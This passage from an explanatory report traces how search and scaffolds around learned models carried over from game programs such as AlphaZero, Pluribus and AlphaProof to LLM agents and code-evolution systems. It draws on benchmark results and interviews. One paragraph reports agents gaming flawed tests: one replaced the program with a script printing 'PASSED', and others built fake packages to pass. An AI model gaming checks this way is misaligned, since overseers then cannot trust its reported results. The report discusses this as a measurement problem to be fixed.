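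The language models took far longer than specialised programs. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 took over five minutes and cost about $0.21 per hand, while Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand on two processors. The highest setting took about 3.5 times as long as the one below it and did slightly better, but the difference of 2.2 is well within the uncertainty.

Some of the losses came from simple errors. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, sometimes treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. It also played too predictably. In one common situation before the shared cards were dealt, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold.

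GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium whatever its opponent does, so it does not look for such habits. The benchmark can therefore make a model look less exploitable than it is, just as a player who always chooses Rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an equilibrium opponent. Provost and colleagues thought the language models were probably highly exploitable, because they seemed to plan for the hand they held and ignored the other hands they might have had. Libratus and Pluribus take all of these hands into account.

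In simpler poker situations, reasoning seems to reduce this weakness. *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, a blog post by weyxie, tested three of Anthropic's models on toy versions of the last betting round. All three did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 came close to an equilibrium and held up against opponents who adapted to them, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 still did poorly. The evidence is weak because the post is an informal log with no figures.

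### Search procedures written by a language model

A language model can also write the search program before the game starts. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write new forms of MCTS. The system repeatedly prompts the model to modify a program, tests the new version in games and keeps good versions for further changes.

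The system develops two kinds of code separately. A search mechanism decides which moves to examine, how to carry values back up the tree and which move to play, and it has to work in every game. A set of game-specific functions supplies priors, position values and, where needed, guesses about hidden information. The separation matters because a mediocre search can win with a good evaluation. Li and colleagues therefore compared each mechanism m with PUCT, using the same game-specific functions for both:

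amplification = (F(m) − F(PUCT)) / (F_max − F(PUCT))

F is the average result, and F_max is the best possible result. If PUCT averages +0.2 in a game where a win counts +1, and the new search averages +0.4, the amplification is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. This puts games with different scoring systems on one scale.

The team ran the whole process five times and compared the best mechanism from each run with 15 established versions of MCTS, at 50 milliseconds per move. The table gives the share of games in which the new mechanisms ranked above two of them:

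| Test games | Number | Ranked above PUCT | Ranked above Gumbel AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65.2% ± 1.7% | 77.7% ± 3.4% |
| Existing games not used in development | 19 | 62.2% ± 3.7% | 92.7% ± 2.3% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70.4% ± 1.1% | 68.1% ± 1.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 52.9% ± 8.0% | 70.4% ± 4.1% |

The improvement carried over to new games, so the mechanisms were not merely fitted to the games used in development. But when a neural network supplied the priors and values, as in AlphaZero, the new searches were only about as good as PUCT.

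The most consistent of the five mechanisms is a modified PUCT. Among other changes, it multiplies the exploration constant c by 1 + 0.05 ln(n), where n is the number of legal moves. This factor is 1.17 for 30 moves. In games with hidden information, it multiplies c by a further 1.25. Removing the new features one at a time gave mixed results in games without neural networks, so no single feature explains its success.

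Specialised engines remained far ahead, winning nearly every game at medium and high settings. Against the engines' easiest settings, the new programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in 9 by 9 Go, but 32–41% in Othello. Li and colleagues concluded that search improves whatever evaluation is available but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

These programs still use explicit search. A language model wrote much of it, but people supplied the basic loop (select, expand, evaluate, back up), chose which functions the model could rewrite, and defined the measure of success.

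### Where games remain a special case

These experiments are relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or using websites. They show that an outer program can get better decisions from a model without changing its weights, and that a language model can improve the outer program. Both results relied on conditions that games meet unusually well.

Li and colleagues could run automatic tests over thousands of matches because every game ends with a score. MAV learned from Stockfish's values for 54 billion chess moves, and few other activities have an evaluator that is so accurate and takes so little computation. Mathematics and programming fall between these two cases, since a program can often check a finished answer but not a partial one. The difficulty of checking partial answers was one of the obstacles DeepSeek's team met.

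A game program can also try a move in its tree and then undo it. An agent can't unsend an email, so it has to predict the result before it acts, and errors in these predictions build up over a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, a ten-step plan is correct throughout about 95% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 35%, so most of the futures that a ten-step search compares would contain a mistake.

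## What the game record implies for scaffolding around AI agents

A scaffold is the hand-written program around a learned model that decides when and how to call it. Many researchers call it a harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include almost everything that turns a language model into an agent, such as tools, memory, prompts and steps in which the model criticises its own work. Common parts include:

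- A retry loop runs the model's code, returns any error message and asks for another attempt.
- A sampling program requests many answers and keeps one that passes a check, or the most common one.
- A planner divides a task into steps and calls the model for each.
- A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.
- A memory manager chooses what stays in the text that the model can see and what to summarise or store elsewhere.

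### The argument from games

The history of game programs suggests an argument that some scaffolds will last:

1. Hand-written search survived when learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation.
2. It survived because it turns computation into better choices while containing little knowledge of any particular game.
3. Some scaffolds also turn computation into better choices while containing little knowledge of the task.
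4. Those scaffolds may therefore survive as models improve.

The continued use of search is well documented in chess, Go, poker and Stratego. But AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent played at a very high level without search, so the pattern does not hold in every game.

The reason search survived is less certain. AlphaZero used the same selection formula in chess, shogi and Go, which suggests that generality mattered. But Stockfish's search contains much chess knowledge, such as the assumption that passing is nearly always worse than moving. Its developers also tuned it for years alongside networks designed for alpha-beta, so part of its success may come from how closely the search and the networks fit each other.

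Some scaffolds resemble search. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe AlphaGo's policy network as a generator of moves and its value network as a verifier. A scaffold that samples solutions and tests them divides the work in the same way.

The argument is weakest in its last step, because a chess network needs an outer program to spend more computation on a hard position, while a reasoning model can do so by writing for longer. The game record therefore gives more support to the claim that agents will keep using extra computation on hard decisions than to the claim that hand-written programs will keep directing it.

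### "The Bitter Lesson"

People who expect scaffolds to disappear often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a more general approach.

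Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" groups search with learning as the methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", and its main example from chess is the deep search that beat Kasparov in 1997. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, and Sutton considered that effort wasted. The continued use of search in game programs is therefore consistent with the essay, as is the removal of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation.

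Sutton recommended building in only "meta-methods", which can discover complicated facts about the world, and leaving the facts themselves to the program. This gives a test for scaffolds. A part that tries alternatives and compares the results should keep its value as models improve, while a part that records a programmer's opinion about the task should lose it:

| Part of a scaffold | Closer to | Reason |
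|---|---|---|
| Retrying until a test passes | Search | More attempts give more chances, and only the test depends on the task |
| Sampling many answers and checking them | Search | The program compares alternatives and contains little else |
| Majority vote | Search, with a low ceiling | It needs no knowledge of the task, but it fails when most samples share a mistake |
| Planner with fixed steps | Hand-written evaluation | The steps express an opinion about how to do the work |
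| Router with hand-written rules | Hand-written evaluation | The rules estimate difficulty, which a model can learn to judge |
| Memory manager | Both | Storing results resembles Stockfish's transposition table, but rules about what to keep are judgements of importance |
| Tools, such as a terminal | Neither | They determine which actions are possible, as the rules of a game do |

The design matters more than the name. A planner that generates several plans, predicts their results and picks the best would count as search.

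### Brown's case against scaffolds

In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and called harnesses a crutch, although he had built the search programs Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm.

His main evidence was recent history. Before reasoning models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models did the same work from a single question, and Brown said the extra structure often made their results worse. He expected scale to make many current scaffolds unnecessary too. He also expected routers to disappear, since OpenAI wanted a single model for all requests, though he said he could be wrong about this.

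Brown accepted that scaffolds help today's products, but he advised developers not to spend six months on one that the next model might make useless. He was fine with tools that a model can choose to use. In chess, for example, he would let a model call a program that checks whether a move is legal, but he objected to letting it play an illegal move and take it back.

Brown's 2026 talks give scaffolds a larger role. According to his lecture slides, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 worked for minutes, and a later model, which won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked for hours, while scaffolds now run for days or weeks. The abstract of his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* lists scaffolds among the methods that raise performance by using more computation.

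Brown gave an example from mathematics in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). An internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, a public model, by asking it for a list of approaches and telling it to explore a promising one. Brown thought a general-purpose scaffold could have found the disproof first by exploring every approach on the list, for perhaps $1,000 to $100,000. This is a guess, since the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew a disproof existed.

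Brown also estimated that each new model cuts the cost of such a result by a factor of 10 or 100, sometimes more. On this view, an expensive scaffold shows what a later model will do cheaply. In his slides, he applies the same idea to safety tests, which typically use less than $100 of computation, although a government could spend $10 million.

Brown judges scaffolds by comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. The best of five answers will usually beat a single answer, but the single attempt should also get five times as much computation. In his slides, he describes parallel sampling as faster than one long chain of reasoning but less efficient. Majority voting raised the score of Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the improvement levelled off before 100 samples.

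More computation also helps some tasks much more than others. Brown contrasted Sudoku, which a program can solve by trying numbers until they fit, with recalling Abraham Lincoln's date of birth. A model that hasn't learned the date will not find it by running for a week. A search-like scaffold works only when the program can recognise a good answer.

### Researchers who expect scaffolds to last

Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records accuracy and cost. After they accounted for cost and for differences between benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

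Most of the specialised scaffolds in this data ran on only one benchmark, and they were usually compared with one particular general scaffold. The gap may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline, or scaffolds that fit their benchmarks too closely. Gundlach and colleagues mention both concerns. They also concede that future models might build whatever tools they need, but consider this less likely.

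They suggest that companies may train a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic could do with its Claude models and the coding program Claude Code. A scaffold might then last because the model has adapted to it, which is a different reason from the one in the argument from games.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer models benefit disproportionately from more computation during a task. That finding doesn't settle whether a scaffold or the model itself should decide how to use the extra computation.

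### AlphaProof: tree search in mathematics

AlphaProof, which DeepMind built in 2024, is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero outside games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it finds proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A position in AlphaProof's search is the list of facts and goals at one point in a proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. The proof assistant Lean determines the new list exactly, just as the rules of chess determine the position after a move. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove them all, so it values the position by the part with the longest estimated proof remaining.

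Hubert and colleagues trained the network on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary mathematical language. They then tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition:

| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
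| Search for 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training for 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training for 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof generated variants of the problem and trained on them before searching again. Kubicek and colleagues' program does something similar during a game.

Training reduced the amount of search needed. The final network solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 simulations, a result that earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Giving the final network 360 times as much search still raised its result by 10.5 percentage points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. These results repeat the pattern from Go and chess, in a field where the number of possible moves has no fixed limit.

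At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of further training on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score. A program like AlphaProof can be very effective, but the gold-medal model in Brown's slides is evidence that it isn't the only way to reach a result. Brown lists that model with reasoning models, separately from scaffolds.

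### AlphaEvolve and simpler loops

AlphaEvolve applies an outer search to computer programs. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a first program and a function that scores any program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
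4. The scoring function tests the new program, and AlphaEvolve stores the result.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) extended the work to 67 problems.

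Novikov and colleagues tested the loop with two ablations. In the first, they gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of drawing on the growing database. Results became clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the second, they used only a small language model, and results on matrix multiplication also became worse. The outer loop and the model both contributed, as search and evaluation do in games.

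Much simpler loops can do nearly as well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, with two basic methods. One sampled many independent programs and kept the best. The other sampled in rounds and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

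How a problem was stated affected the results more than the search method did. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods matched it. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found a known circle packing in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them.

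*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives some evidence for more elaborate search. With a 30-billion-parameter model, a basic evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many tests as the full method to match its result on one circle-packing problem. A better search algorithm can therefore save computation, even if a simpler one eventually reaches the same result.

Fixed steps inside the loop look less useful. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes an outer search that lets an agent inspect data, write tests and revise its ideas freely in each round. On held-out data, its best program had an error of 0.12, against 0.23 and 0.50 for two systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps. CVEvolve's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the systems differed in other ways, but the result fits the distinction between search and hand-written judgement, because the best system kept the outer loop and let the model decide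 what to do inside it.

Programs can also search for better scaffolds, but noise makes this difficult. Gideoni and colleagues tested scaffolds that automated methods had designed for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On new problems, all of them did worse than a simple majority vote. The methods had tested each candidate only a few times and picked the one with the highest score, so they tended to select scaffolds that had scored well by luck, just as a game search can select a move that its evaluation overrates.

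### The same model in different scaffolds

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the whole scaffold, and some find large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. *SpatialBench* (2025) reports large gaps in biological data analysis, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports them in simulated customer service, though with only 15 tasks.

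Two studies from October 2026 find much smaller differences on software tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds each. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The table shows selected results from all five sources:

| Tasks | Model | Scaffolds | Lowest and highest score |
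|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 34% and 68% |
| SpatialBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 38% and 62% |
| Customer service | GPT-4o | 4 | 40% and 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 70% and 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 81% and 84% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 3 | 84% and 92% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | 3 | 96% and 98% |

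Liu and Han also reran the same scaffold without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, this altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as changing the scaffold did. Many published differences between scaffolds come from single runs, so they could be partly chance. Others may come from a faulty connection between a scaffold and a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when the researchers connected it properly.

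Some effects were real but depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

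The reverse experiment keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark Liu and Han also cite, scores differed by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, and by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results, the choice of scaffold 0.3%, and the difficulty of the individual task 32%.

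Scaffolds may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the two ranges cover different scaffolds and the second combines two models. Scores near the top of a test also leave less room for differences, which limits what the Kimi K3 result can show. The pattern may not hold for other kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds, and found a reliability of 0.85 for reproducing research results but only 0.15 for using websites.

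These results support Brown's prediction for one kind of scaffold. In software tasks, strong models need little help from elaborate prompts, special editing tools and rules for managing context. But the comparisons mostly don't test the search-like parts of scaffolds, because they give each agent one attempt and don't vary how many solutions a program generates and compares. The AlphaEvolve ablations and the tests of AlphaProof with different search budgets are closer to the experiment of removing search from AlphaGo Zero, and in both cases the outer program clearly helped.

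### Agents without a simulator or a score

The main objection to the argument from games is that many agents lack an exact simulator and a clear final result. In Brown's example, a robot that breaks something cannot undo the action.

Some important tasks provide both a way to try actions and see their exact results, and a reliable check of the outcome. A coding agent can copy a project, change the copy, run its tests and delete it. Lean gives AlphaProof an exact result for every tactic and a reliable check of the finished proof. In such tasks, an outer program can search much as a game program does, though learning to estimate the value of unfinished work may still be hard, as DeepSeek found.

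AlphaZero's developers could take the scoring rule from the game, but defining a clear score for other tasks can take a great deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues limit AlphaEvolve's scope to tasks that don't need manual experiments.

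Automatic checks can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original benchmark. In one task, the tests accepted a function that always returned "false". The original grading system gave full marks to an agent that changed no source code and replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". When some models could not download a software package, they built a fake one that passed the tests.

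Search can make this problem worse. Suppose a scaffold keeps sampling independent answers and submits the first one that passes the check:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Chance that it is wrong but passes | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If every right answer passes, the last column is the first column divided by the sum of the first two. More attempts raise the chance that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. A small flaw in the check therefore does the most damage on the hardest tasks, where a scaffold needs the most attempts.

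Brown rejected the idea that models can improve only where success is easy to check. He pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports. Such reports have no simple test of success, but people can tell good ones from bad. This is evidence that training can work with unclear goals. It gives less support to an outer search, which would need a person or another model to judge every candidate.

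### Whether an explicit search is easier to inspect

Even if models learn to do a scaffold's work, developers might keep an outer program because they can read it. An explicit tree search can record every option it considered, with each option's value and visit count. By contrast, Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of puzzles and specialised experiments to find a single future move inside Leela's network.

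In Cicero, a 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, a planning system chose concrete actions and a language model wrote messages that followed from them. Brown told Latent Space that this design made Cicero easy to steer and interpret, and that several AI safety researchers had contacted him because they found the approach promising.

Novikov and colleagues had a similar reason for using AlphaEvolve to improve how Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. AlphaEvolve produced a formula, a few lines long, that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The team preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could understand, predict and debug it. The readable part here was the formula, which engineers could use without studying the search that found it.

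People can read a program's search tree and still not understand the evaluations the search depends on. In the ring attacks on KataGo, the tree would show which moves the program had examined, but not why its network had misjudged the ring.
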